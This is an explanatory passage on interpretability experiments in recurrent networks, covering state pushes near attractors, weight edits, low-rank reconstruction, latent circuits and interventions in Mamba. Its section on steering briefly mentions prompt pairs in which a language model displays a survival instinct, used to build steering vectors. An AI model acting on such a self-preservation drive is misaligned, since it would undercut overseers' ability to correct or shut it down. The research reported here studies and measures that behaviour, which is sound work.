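Near a fixed point with Jacobian $J$, a small push $\delta$ becomes $J^k\delta$ after $k$ steps without input. If the push lies along an eigenvector, each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue. A push of size 1 then develops like this:

| Eigenvalue | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 38 |

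A line attractor needs one eigenvalue very close to 1 and the others clearly smaller. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the slowest direction in their review-reading LSTM had a memory of 1,000 words, and the next two had memories of about 100 words. A direction with memory $\tau$ keeps a fraction $e^{-k/\tau}$ of a push after $k$ words. By the end of a 175-word review, a push along the slowest direction should keep about 84% of its size, and a push along either of the next two about 17%.

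A push at right angles to the line of fixed points does not always fade. In the running-maximum pair, the fixed points lie along the axis of unit A, so a push of (0, 1), which changes only unit B, is perpendicular to the line. The Jacobian at (5, 0) turns this push into (1, 0), which lies on the line and lasts, whereas a push of (1, −1) vanishes.

To predict this, the researcher needs two vectors for each eigenvalue. The right eigenvector $r$ is the direction in which a push persists, and the left eigenvector $\ell$ measures how much of a push ends up there. If the vectors are scaled so that $\ell \cdot r = 1$ and the eigenvalue is 1, the lasting effect of a push is

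$$(\ell \cdot \delta)\,r.$$

For the pair, $r = (1, 0)$ and $\ell = (1, 1)$. The push $\delta = (0, 1)$ gives $\ell \cdot \delta = 1$, and the push $\delta = (1, -1)$ gives $\ell \cdot \delta = 0$.

Pushing the state could refute the line-attractor account in several ways. If a small push along $r$ faded within a few words, the network couldn't be storing evidence as a position on the line. If the push grew, the line would not be stable. If a push with $\ell \cdot \delta = 0$ lasted for a whole review, the network would have some other memory that the account leaves out. If the push along $r$ persisted without changing the network's verdict, the line would exist but the verdict wouldn't depend on it.

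Pushes of several sizes would also distinguish a continuous line of attractors from a row of separate ones placed close together, which can look like a line. In such a row, a small push from one attractor toward the next would fade, while a larger push would make the state settle at the next attractor.

Large pushes can make the linear prediction wrong, because the Jacobian describes only the slope at the fixed point. At 0.96, the slope of the one-unit network is 0.17. If a push lowers the state by 0.1, the linear prediction for the next step is 0.941, and the network reaches 0.937. If a push lowers it by 1.2, to −0.24, the linear prediction is 0.76, followed by a return to 0.96, but the network goes to about −0.45 and continues to its other attractor at −0.96. This doesn't refute the claim that 0.96 is an attractor, since the push carried the state past the boundary at 0 between the two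 attractors. A large push may also produce a state that the network never reaches by itself, which makes any outcome harder to interpret.

### Adding up sentiment along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who proposed the line-attractor account of sentiment networks, compared the two eigenvectors with the changes that words cause in the state. At fixed points all along the line, $\ell \cdot \delta$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words. The vector $r$ pointed along the curve of fixed points, much more closely than random vectors did. A positive word should therefore move the state by a similar amount wherever it occurs, and the movement should last, so that the network in effect counts positive and negative words.

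In this analysis, words push the state, and the researchers did not report pushing it themselves. A useful extra test would be to move the state along the line during a neutral stretch of a review, by as much as "great" moves it. The final score should then rise by about as much as if the word had been there.

Predictions over a whole review need some caution. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point had an error of around 10% after one step, and these errors accumulated over many steps until the trajectories diverged. The linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor result came from approximation errors rather than a limit on what linear models can do. The 84% figure above is therefore a rough guide, and it is safer to run the real network with and without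 the push and measure the difference.

The line attractor appeared in most combinations of network type and dataset. In one exception, the state of a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

The account also extends to tasks with more than two answers. According to the preprint *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors in a network that sorts text into $N$ categories form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions. With three categories this is a triangle, so a push should persist along two independent directions instead of one.

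### Removing the effect of "not"

A network that only counts words would treat "not bad" as negative. The gated networks were a few percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, so they had to be doing more than counting words. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for this additional mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about four points.

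They began with an artificial language in which the right answer was known at every step. Each ordinary word added between −2 and 2 to a running total. The word "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The trained network kept the total along a line of fixed points. "Extremely" pushed the state off the line for one step and "not" for four, exactly as long as each word's effect was supposed to last.

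The Jacobian at nearby fixed points had a very fast-decaying direction that matched "extremely" and an oscillating pair that matched "not". Removing the fast-decaying direction from the state just after "extremely" eliminated the doubling of "bad", and removing the oscillating pair after "not" eliminated the reversal. The researchers ranked the directions by how much damage their removal did, which could favour a chance result. However, a separate measure, the angle between each direction and the push, identified the same ones.

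To find which words act as modifiers in real reviews, the researchers placed the state on the line, fed in each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much it changed the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". The states these words produced lay mostly in a plane away from the line, with two directions explaining 96.2% of their variance. On average, pushes along the two directions decayed with time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Each word therefore multiplies them by about 0.68 and 0.79, so even the slower effect falls to about a tenth after ten words.

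If, as this account holds, the line adds up sentiment and the other directions handle modifiers, then removing those other directions should impair only the handling of modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo projected the state out of a three-dimensional modifier subspace at every step. The network then responded to "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much as it did to "awesome", but still added up the ordinary sentiment of words. Accuracy across the test set dropped to its level on shuffled reviews. Projecting out a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

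This is good evidence that the network needs the modifier subspace to handle context. It is less direct evidence for the line, which the experiment did not alter. Projecting out the line wouldn't help much, because the readout is aligned with it, so the network would lose its answer whether or not it stored evidence there.

The random subspace is also a fairly weak control. The GRU's state has at least 194 dimensions, so three random directions contain less than 2% of its variance on average. A stronger control would remove a subspace in which the state moves as much as in the modifier subspace. Removing the modifier subspace and shuffling the words reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but they may have caused errors on different reviews. Comparing the errors review by review would show whether the two manipulations disrupt the same computation.

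Two smaller experiments tested effects at the beginning and end of a review. The GRU's learned starting state lies off the line and resembles the state after an intensifier, which suggests that the network gives extra weight to opening words. Removing the modifier directions from the starting state alone reduced test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect. Each sentiment word also moves the readout further at first than it does in the long run, and the excess takes about 50 steps to fade, so the last words of a review count for more. Adding 50 blank tokens to let this excess fade made the network misclassify only 20 more test reviews. The fixed-point analysis correctly identified both effects, but they contribute very little to performance.

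### Switching that depends on noise

Fixed points found without input can also be a poor guide to what a network does with input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent ReLU networks to turn random noise into outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Such a model switches at random between states that an observer can't see, and each state has its own probabilities for the visible outputs. The simplest model they used had two hidden states and a 5% chance of switching at each step.

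The fixed-point analysis found that, without input, every trajectory ended at the same fixed point. This contradicts the explanation that such a network has one attractor for each hidden state and that noise knocks it from one to another. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit, lingering in a slow region for each output and then crossing quickly to the next. The size of the orbit increased with the variance of the noise.

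Torre and colleagues restarted the network many times from the same state with different noise. Trajectories that began in a slow region spread apart, and some crossed while others stayed, but trajectories that began during a crossing remained close together. So noise determines when the network switches, but has little influence once the switch is under way.

They traced the switch to six "kick neurons", three for each direction of crossing. In a slow region, the input to these neurons is well below the ReLU threshold. As the state approaches the edge of the region, the input rises close to the threshold, where a little noise can turn the neurons on. Two larger groups of neurons accumulate noise. Each group excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

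To test this account, the researchers scaled either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise reaching the accumulating group that drives them. They ran the altered and unaltered networks for 60 steps from the same starting states with identical noise.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The state stays in its current slow region |
| Remove the noise to the accumulating group | The state stays in its current slow region |
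| Double either one | The state crosses but overshoots the other region |
| Change neurons outside the accumulating groups | The state keeps switching |

The state is unlikely to have stayed trapped for 60 steps by chance. The two-state process itself would go that long without switching only about 5% of the time, and the matched unaltered runs did switch. The account also explains why doubling causes an overshoot, since a stronger kick should carry the state further. If the kick neurons were just generally important, we would expect silencing and doubling them to cause some damage, but not to have opposite effects.

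The control neurons suit the noise experiment better than the silencing experiment, because the researchers chose them from outside the accumulating groups. A better control for silencing would be three other neurons that are about as active during a crossing as the silenced ones. The account also predicts an asymmetry worth testing. If only one set of kick neurons is silenced, a state that starts on the far side should cross once and then get stuck.

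The researchers also counted critical pairs of eigenvalues, which are associated with sustained rotation. A complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the state as well as scaling it, and if their magnitude is close to 1, the rotation neither dies out nor grows. Silencing the kick neurons or removing their noise eliminated the critical pairs, while doubling the noise left their number unchanged. This matches the behaviour, since the state collapsed to a single fixed point when the pairs were eliminated and kept orbiting when they remained.

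However, the eigenvalues are not fully independent evidence. The Jacobian of a ReLU network omits any unit that is switched off, so silencing the kick neurons removes their connections from the calculation. Removing the noise has much the same effect, because the state then stays where those neurons are off. The loss of critical pairs shows that the rotation depends on the kick neurons' connections, but the trapped trajectories are more direct evidence that switching depends on them.

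### Loops in networks that navigate

In the preprint *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim to have found an attractor that is a loop. They trained recurrent networks to find a goal in mazes and to play simple video games. In the maze task, the agent sees only the nine squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has learned on the next attempt. Once the agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced the same closed loop on every attempt. Li and colleagues call this loop a limit cycle, a repeating trajectory to which nearby trajectories return.

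The researchers tested the claim by adding random noise to the hidden state at a single step. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its loop. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it often wandered for much longer. They suggest that moving enemies and fish make the observations less repetitive in those games, so there is less to bring the state back.

They also followed pairs of runs that began almost identically and averaged the logarithm of the change in their separation over 1,000 steps. A negative average means the separation shrinks. At −0.05 per step, for example, less than 1% of a push would remain after 100 steps. The averages were mostly negative in trained networks and positive in networks with random weights.

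A third check, on the Jacobian along one maze agent's loop, can miss instability. The researchers treated the network as if it changed continuously in time and required every eigenvalue of $J - I$ to have a negative real part, where $J$ is the Jacobian of one step and $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue of −1.2 in $J$ becomes −2.2 in $J - I$ and passes this check. But the network updates in discrete steps, so a push along its eigenvector would flip sign and grow by 20% at each step.

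Even a clear return to the loop is weak evidence of what the network has learned, because a trivial unit can do the same. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the single unit $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$ settles into alternating between 4/3 and 2/3, and it returns to this loop after a push because each step halves the push's effect. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a network shrinks differences between states within some region and receives a repeating input, it has exactly one repeating trajectory there and approaches it from anywhere in the region.

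They therefore looked for loops that could sustain themselves. They took 100,000 random hidden states and fed each one the observations from a successful route repeatedly for 1,000 steps. Many states settled into loops, but most of those loops produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have led to different observations and broken the loop. Only a minority produced actions that would lead to the observations they were being fed. This criterion is stricter than returning after a push. It also suggests that the push test should fail when a push is large enough to move the state into one of the other loops.

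#### Injecting a learned state

Li and colleagues also intervened on the hidden state to test what the loop contains. They drew each route as a heat map and used canonical correlation analysis to find directions in the hidden state that varied together with features of the routes. In trained networks, the ten best-matched directions all had correlations above 0.7. They then took the hidden state of a maze agent that had already settled on a good route and gave it to the same agent at the start of an episode, either whole or with some of these directions replaced by noise.

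| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps before the agent settles on its route |
|---|---|
| No memory | About 250 |
| The learned state | About 50 |
| The learned state, with only the best-matched directions kept and the rest randomized | About 50 |
| The learned state, with only the best-matched directions randomized | About 250 |

The last two rows show that the harm depended on which directions the researchers randomized. The intervention that kept the best-matched directions still worked, even though it replaced everything else with noise. The description of the experiment doesn't give the number of directions they counted as best-matched. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier preprint on a similar agent, reports a consistent result. Disturbing the directions most correlated with behaviour doubled the length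 of the agent's paths and halved its success rate.

These results are good evidence about where the network keeps information about the route, but much weaker evidence about whether it keeps that information in a limit cycle. If a network instead stored the goal's position at a fixed point and worked out each move from there, injecting its learned state would also save the agent from exploring. Randomizing the directions that held the position would also remove that advantage. The experiment measured how soon the agent settled, which doesn't reveal the path its hidden state took.

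Li and colleagues conclude from the row in which most of the state was noise that the randomized directions are irrelevant to the task. But if the loop attracts nearby states as they claim, the network may have returned those directions to their usual values within a few steps, and they could still matter later in the route. Recording the hidden state after the injection would distinguish the two possibilities.

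A stronger test of the loop would inject states from different moments along the route. A researcher could place the agent at the start of the maze and give it the state it normally has halfway along the route. If the network stores the goal as a fixed piece of information, the mismatch should make little difference. If the state's position on the loop helps determine the next move, the agent should make wrong moves at first and then recover at about the rate at which small pushes fade.

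## Editing the recurrent weights

Editing the recurrent weights changes the rule that generates every later hidden state, on every input, so the network's original trajectory may no longer exist. Pushing the hidden state leaves that rule unchanged, so the state can return to its original trajectory.

The running-maximum pair shows the difference. Its recurrent matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

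The 1 in the top right corner carries B's value to A. Changing it to 0 deletes that connection, so A's update becomes $A_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{t-1})$, while B's stays the same. Here are the resulting outputs, next to those of a pair in which a researcher instead sets A, the receiving unit, to zero once, straight after step 2:

| Step | Input | Intact pair | A cleared once after step 2 | Connection from B to A deleted |
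|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The cleared pair loses the 5 but keeps its original update rule, so its output is correct again once it reads the 6. The pair with the deleted connection also outputs the 6 but loses it one step later, because it cannot carry a new maximum forward.

A search for fixed points would miss this damage, because the deletion stops new values from entering the memory but leaves the memory itself intact. With zero input, every state (s, 0) is still a fixed point, and nearby states still settle on that line. If a researcher set A to 7, it would stay at 7.

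Weight edits can also be more selective than state edits. Holding unit A at zero removes its effect on every unit it feeds, including itself, whereas deleting only the weight from A to B leaves A's memory in place. Weight edits are therefore the natural way to test a claim about a connection. But editing many weights at once can have very different effects in different networks. Strengthening the kernels by 20% helped the Sokoban network on larger boards. In a navigation network from Hawes and Nolan's 2026 preprint, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, strengthening all the recurrent weights by 10% cut the reward rate to 12.8%.

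### Rebuilding the matrix from its largest parts

A trained network with 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights, and few of them have a recognizable function individually. Researchers therefore often divide the matrix into patterns. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, w_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part measures how far the network's activity extends along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $s_i$, and sends it out along $w_i$. The running-maximum pair needs only one part, with $s = 2$, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. This part sends the sum of the two units to A and the negative of that sum to B.

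In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks whose weight matrix is the sum of a random matrix and a few rank-one matrices. They showed that the activity of these networks occupies few dimensions and derived it directly from the connectivity. This suggests testing ordinary trained networks by keeping the $k$ strongest rank-one parts of the weight matrix, deleting the rest and measuring performance.

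In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) ran this test on networks of 100 tanh units with unconstrained weights. One task was to integrate one of two noisy inputs, selected by a context signal, and the other was to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency. Fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity, but an example network for the first task needed 88 of its 100 parts to regain its original performance, and one for the second needed 86.

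These networks may need most of their connectivity, or singular values may be a poor guide to which parts they need. Suppose one part has a singular value of 10, but the activity extends only 0.01 along its input direction. That part contributes 0.1 to the next update. A second part has a singular value of 1, but the activity extends 2 along its input direction, so it contributes 2. Keeping only the part with the larger singular value would discard the larger contribution.

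### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the network's next state. To remove a direction $a$ of length 1 from everything the recurrent weights send out, they used

$$\hat{W} = W - a\,(a^\top W).$$

They then proceeded as follows:

1. Choose more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories.
2. At each state, find the direction whose removal most changes the next state, then further directions perpendicular to it.
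3. Scale every direction by the size of the change it causes, and combine them all into a single ranked list. These are the operative dimensions.
4. Rebuild the matrix from the first $k$ of them and run the network.

They also ranked the directions that the weights read from, using an analogous procedure.

| Task | Singular directions needed (one example network) | Operative output directions needed | Operative input directions needed |
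|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

A rebuilt network passed if its error was no more than four times the original's, which is a fairly lenient criterion. But the rebuilt networks also reproduced the original trajectories, including activity that doesn't affect the output, so they didn't just produce the right output by a different method.

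The small numbers are less surprising given how the method ranks directions. If $r$ is the units' activity at a chosen state, removing $a$ changes the recurrent input $Wr$ by $a\,(a^\top W r)$. This change is largest when $a$ points along $Wr$ and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to it. The method therefore ranks output directions by how much recurrent input the network sends along them. When activity has few dimensions, so does the recurrent input, and a short list of directions will nearly always reproduce it. Krause and colleagues note this link and found that networks producing more sine waves at once needed more dimensions.

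The experiment shows that the network can do without most of the matrix on the trajectories the researchers sampled, but not that it can do so elsewhere. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead, the dimensions they found worked much less well for the task. Dimensions found in one context also worked poorly in the other, whereas dimensions found on trials with one choice worked comparatively well on trials with the other choice. This fits an account in which each context has its own line attractor, with both choices along it.

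### Why a weak direction can matter

A direction that contributes very little can still determine the outcome if it acts where trajectories diverge. For example, the one-unit tanh network ends near 0.96 if it starts at 0.01 and near −0.96 if it starts at −0.01. A connection that supplied only the initial 0.01 would account for almost none of the variance in activity but would determine the final state.

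Krause and colleagues found a similar case in an integration network. With 60 singular parts, the network's trajectories for the two choices correctly went to separate endpoints. Adding the 61st sent both to the same endpoint. This part substantially changed the dynamics only in the region where trials begin, but nothing later in the trial could correct the error. The full network also contained this part but worked properly, so other parts must have compensated for it.

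Ranking by immediate effect doesn't completely solve this problem. Adding the first few operative dimensions often made performance worse, because they mattered mainly late in a trial and couldn't sustain the activity needed earlier.

Weak directions can also matter because small errors accumulate. Hawes and Nolan used reinforcement learning to train agents to stop in a 10-unit-wide reward zone on a 200-unit track. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to estimate its location by adding up its speed over time. An uncorrected error of 0.2 units per step would add up to the width of the zone in 50 steps.

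In the example network analysed most closely, the two strongest parts of the recurrent matrix, called modes, tracked location. Keeping the five strongest modes was enough for the agent to collect over 75% of rewards, but it needed at least 224 to collect more than 99%. When the agent moved at half its usual speeds, a network with 128 modes collected no rewards on uncued trials.

To find out what the weak modes contributed, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step. The location signal in the first two modes became slightly wrong, and the full network corrected it on the next step. They then repeated the experiment but reduced the matrix to two modes just before the correction. The error remained, and its size and direction depended on the agent's location. Limiting the weight edit in time, like a windowed ablation, separates the failure to correct this error from damage that a permanently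 reduced network would have accumulated earlier.

They also edited the connections between modes, testing the network at half speed on uncued trials. Deleting the self-connection of either of the first two modes reduced reward to zero, as did removing those modes' inputs from weaker ones. Removing the inputs to weaker modes left reward above 99%. Deleting a set of inputs removes their average contribution as well as any correction they carry. Replacing the inputs with their average would show how much of the damage came from losing the correction. The single-step experiment partly addresses this concern, because errors varied with speed in a two-dimensional version of the task, which a constant shift alone would not explain.

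These results are compatible with those of Krause and colleagues. Hawes and Nolan ranked modes by singular value, so their figure of 224 may overstate how many directions the network needs. But their experiments at new speeds expose a risk in choosing directions from a network's usual trajectories. A direct test would be to find the operative dimensions at normal speed, rebuild the matrix from them and run the agent at half speed.

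The result also depends on the performance measure. In the two-dimensional task, networks with 64 modes earned as much reward as the full network, but they navigated less efficiently and their activity predicted location less accurately.

### Editing a connection in a small circuit

Low-rank reconstruction shows which patterns a network needs, but doesn't explain how they produce a decision. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, address this by looking for a small circuit that generates the large network's activity. Let $y$ be the large network's state and $x$ the state of the small circuit. The model is

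$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + M_{\mathrm{in}}u), \qquad z = M_{\mathrm{out}}x.$$

Each column of $Q$ is the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to one node of the small circuit. The columns have unit length and are perpendicular to one another. The matrix $M$ holds the connections between nodes, $u$ is the task input, $z$ is the output and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $x$ changes.

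To fit the model, the researchers run the small circuit on the same trials as the large network and use $Q$ to convert the circuit's states into predictions of the large network's activity. They then adjust $Q$ and the circuit's weights by gradient descent until the predictions match the activity and the circuit produces the right outputs. The procedure does not use the large network's weights.

Langdon and Engel applied this to a network of 50 units that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Their circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on held-out trials. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so on motion trials the colour signal couldn't drive the choice.

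If the fit is exact and some further conditions hold, the two sets of connections satisfy $Q^\top W Q = M$. In the example network, the weights calculated from the left side had a correlation of 0.89 with those in the fitted circuit. The same relation translates a change to one small-circuit connection into a change to the large network. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\varepsilon$ becomes

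$$\Delta W = \varepsilon\, q_i q_j^\top,$$

where $q_i$ is column $i$ of $Q$.

For example, suppose node 1 corresponds to equal activity in units 1 and 2, and node 2 to equal activity in units 3 and 4. Then $q_1 = (1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q_2 = (0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. To lower the connection from node 2 to node 1 by 0.4, the researcher lowers each of the four weights from units 3 and 4 to units 1 and 2 by 0.2. No other connection between nodes changes, because the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular.

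Langdon and Engel tested two such edits. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should let irrelevant colour influence choices on motion trials. Weakening the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node should make right choices rarer on colour trials. Both predicted effects occurred in the small circuit, and also in the large network when the edits were translated to it.

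This is stronger evidence than the close fit to activity, because the circuit predicted both the kind of mistake and the context in which it would appear. Random damage would be unlikely to produce both. The researchers describe the effects as similar in the two networks, which supports the direction of each prediction more than its exact size. A good control would be an equally large edit between two nodes that, according to the circuit, should not affect the choice.

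The fitted circuit also helped distinguish information the network uses from information that can merely be decoded. A linear decoder found a strong motion signal even on colour trials, which seemed to contradict the claim that the network suppresses that signal. But pushing the state along the decoder's direction hardly changed choices on motion trials, whereas an equally large push along the circuit's motion direction shifted them as predicted.

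### Different circuits and hidden connections

Several small circuits might fit the same activity, so Langdon and Engel trained 200 large networks and fitted 100 circuits to each, starting from different random values. For each network, they kept the ten circuits that best fitted the test data. The connections of the best circuit in each set had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine. This is good evidence that the procedure usually finds one answer among circuits of the chosen form. It doesn't rule out equally good circuits with more nodes, different node labels or a map $Q$ whose columns aren't perpendicular.

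The circuits of the 200 networks formed three clusters. Langdon and Engel describe all three as using the same suppression mechanism, but networks in one of the smaller clusters shifted the irrelevant motion signal towards "left" instead of suppressing it, and compensated with a bias in the colour signal. An edit that removed one of these biases might therefore affect that cluster differently from the main one.

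Confirming a circuit in one kind of network doesn't establish it in another. Langdon and Engel found similar inhibition in networks with ReLU and softplus units. But Tolmachev and Engel (2025) report in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that networks with different activation functions can develop qualitatively different circuits for cognitive tasks. These networks also generalized differently to unfamiliar inputs.

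Some connections may have no visible effect on a network's activity. In the preprint *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two linear networks with different connectivity but identical hidden dynamics and outputs. Adding noise to the inputs didn't distinguish them. But when they trained both networks on the same task, the outputs diverged, and only one network's error stopped falling for a while.

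Training is a series of weight edits, and a single deliberate edit can likewise reveal a connection that previously had no effect on activity. Suppose two networks are identical except that the weight from unit C to unit A is 0 in the first and 5 in the second. While C is silent, both networks have the same activity. If a researcher adds a connection from unit B that makes C active, C's signal reaches A only in the second network.

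Langdon and Engel's translated edits would miss such a difference if the small circuit fitted perfectly, because the edits read from and write to only the directions in $Q$. If the activity never leaves those directions, weights that read from other directions have no effect before or after the edit. Testing those weights requires an edit that sends activity into the other directions.

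## Interventions in state-space language models

Because Mamba computes new decay factors for every token, a researcher can change its update rule at a single step or for a single kind of token without editing any weights.

### Mamba's update and where to edit it

A Mamba layer has many parallel channels. Each receives one number per token and keeps a small state vector of its own. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out the update, which for one channel is

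$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a} \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t + D x_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w \cdot u_t + b).$$

$x_t$ is the channel's input, $y_t$ is its output, and $u_t$ contains the inputs to all the layer's channels. The entries of $a$ are fixed negative numbers, and $D$, $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. The layer computes $B_t$ and $C_t$ from $u_t$, so they also change with every token. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive.

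The step size appears twice in the update because it controls both forgetting and writing. Suppose a one-entry state holds 5, $a$ is −1, $B_t$ is 1 and the new input is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the state becomes 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7, which is mostly old content. With a step size of 3, it becomes 0.2 + 6 = 6.2, which is nearly all new. If a researcher sets the step size to 0, the state stays at 5 and the token is not written to it.

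Before this update, a short convolution mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens before it. After the update, the layer multiplies $y_t$ by a gate computed from the current token. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that carries information from one layer to the next. Researchers have intervened at all these stages.

| What the researcher edits | What the edit removes | What it leaves in place |
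|---|---|---|
| State, set to zero after a token | Everything the layer's state has stored so far | The last few tokens in the convolution, and the states of other layers |
| Δ, set to exactly zero | The token's effect on the state | Older content, which the layer can still read out |
| Δ, set to a constant | The model's control over which tokens to store strongly | Storage and forgetting at a fixed rate |
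| Gate, set to zero | The channel's output at that token | The channel's state |
| Layer output, set to zero | Everything the layer adds to the residual stream | The layer's own state |
| Convolution, contribution of the previous token | The direct route from that token into the layer's current input | Whatever the state already holds |

In the plain recurrent networks of earlier sections, a unit's value is both its memory and its output, so clearing it removes both. Mamba separates memory from output. On a fixed text, information moves only forward through the tokens and upward through the layers, so closing a gate can't affect the state of its own layer, though it does affect the states of later layers. Editing the whole convolution is less selective, because the convolution supplies the state's input.

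Mamba-2, a later version, groups the channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one step size. Groups of heads also share $B_t$ and $C_t$. Removing one channel of the state therefore affects every head in the group, as the preprint *GHOST* (2026) points out.

### Methods carried over from transformers

In 2024, researchers mostly tested whether methods designed for transformers would work on Mamba at all. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, which first appeared as a 2024 preprint, tried steering. They used pairs of prompts from an existing dataset by Rimsky and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair answer the same question in opposite ways, and one of them displays a behaviour such as a survival instinct. The usual steering vector is the difference between the average residual streams on the two kinds of prompt.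 Paulo and colleagues also computed the difference between the average states,

$$v = \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{opposite}],$$

and added a multiple of $v$ to the state.

Steering through the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Steering through the state also worked, both in Mamba and in RWKV, another recurrent language model. Using both together had a slightly larger effect than using one, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a vector added to the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds little.

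They also added a vector to RWKV's state once, before its response, and the model wrote a whole story in French. This doesn't establish that the edit lasted in the state, because after a few words the model's input also included its own French, which could have kept it in that language even if the edit had faded. Feeding the same fixed text to the steered and unsteered models, then comparing their predictions at each token, would show how long the edit itself lasts.

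Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They used prompts such as "Then Ana, Ben and Cal went to the park. Ana and Cal gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ben". It was about 96% accurate on such prompts.

Two layers, 0 and 39, stood out when researchers replaced layer inputs with values from a prompt with a different name, and again when they set layer outputs to zero. To find which layers move information between tokens, they patched the convolution inputs of every layer with values from the altered prompt, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. In 82% of cases, layer 0 did not need restoring, so its importance mostly comes from processing each token separately.

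Layer 39 stores a name one token late, either because an earlier layer had already moved the name forward or because layer 39's own convolution did so. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's contributions separately. Patching the previous token's contribution at the position just after each name caused the damage, which suggests that layer 39's convolution moved the name. Editing the layer's state at the name itself would therefore have been one token too early.

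They then changed the names by editing the input to layer 39's state update. For each name, they averaged this input at the position after the name. When they subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's, the model ranked the new answer above the old one more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the fourth and fifth, where the names appear for the second time.

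Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that the state represents names linearly. However, they edited the layer's input, from which the layer also computes Δ, $B_t$ and $C_t$. A new name can therefore change both what the layer writes to the state and how strongly it writes. The experiment shows that names have a linear code in the layer's input. Adding the same kind of difference directly to the state would test whether the state also represents them linearly. They did edit the state directly, but to test when the layer needs the information. Patching the state had an effect from the token after a name through the last token, where the layer outputs the answer.

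Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) adapted rank-one model editing to state-space language models. The method adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. According to *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, a June preprint by Jiang and Zhang (2026), the study located factual associations in state-space layers in the middle of the network. Jiang and Zhang list this among the results that need rechecking, because one method may find only some of the components that matter in models whose channels share a step size. That warning applies more clearly to Mamba-2 than to this study, which came out in April 2024, before Mamba-2 existed.

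### The state sink

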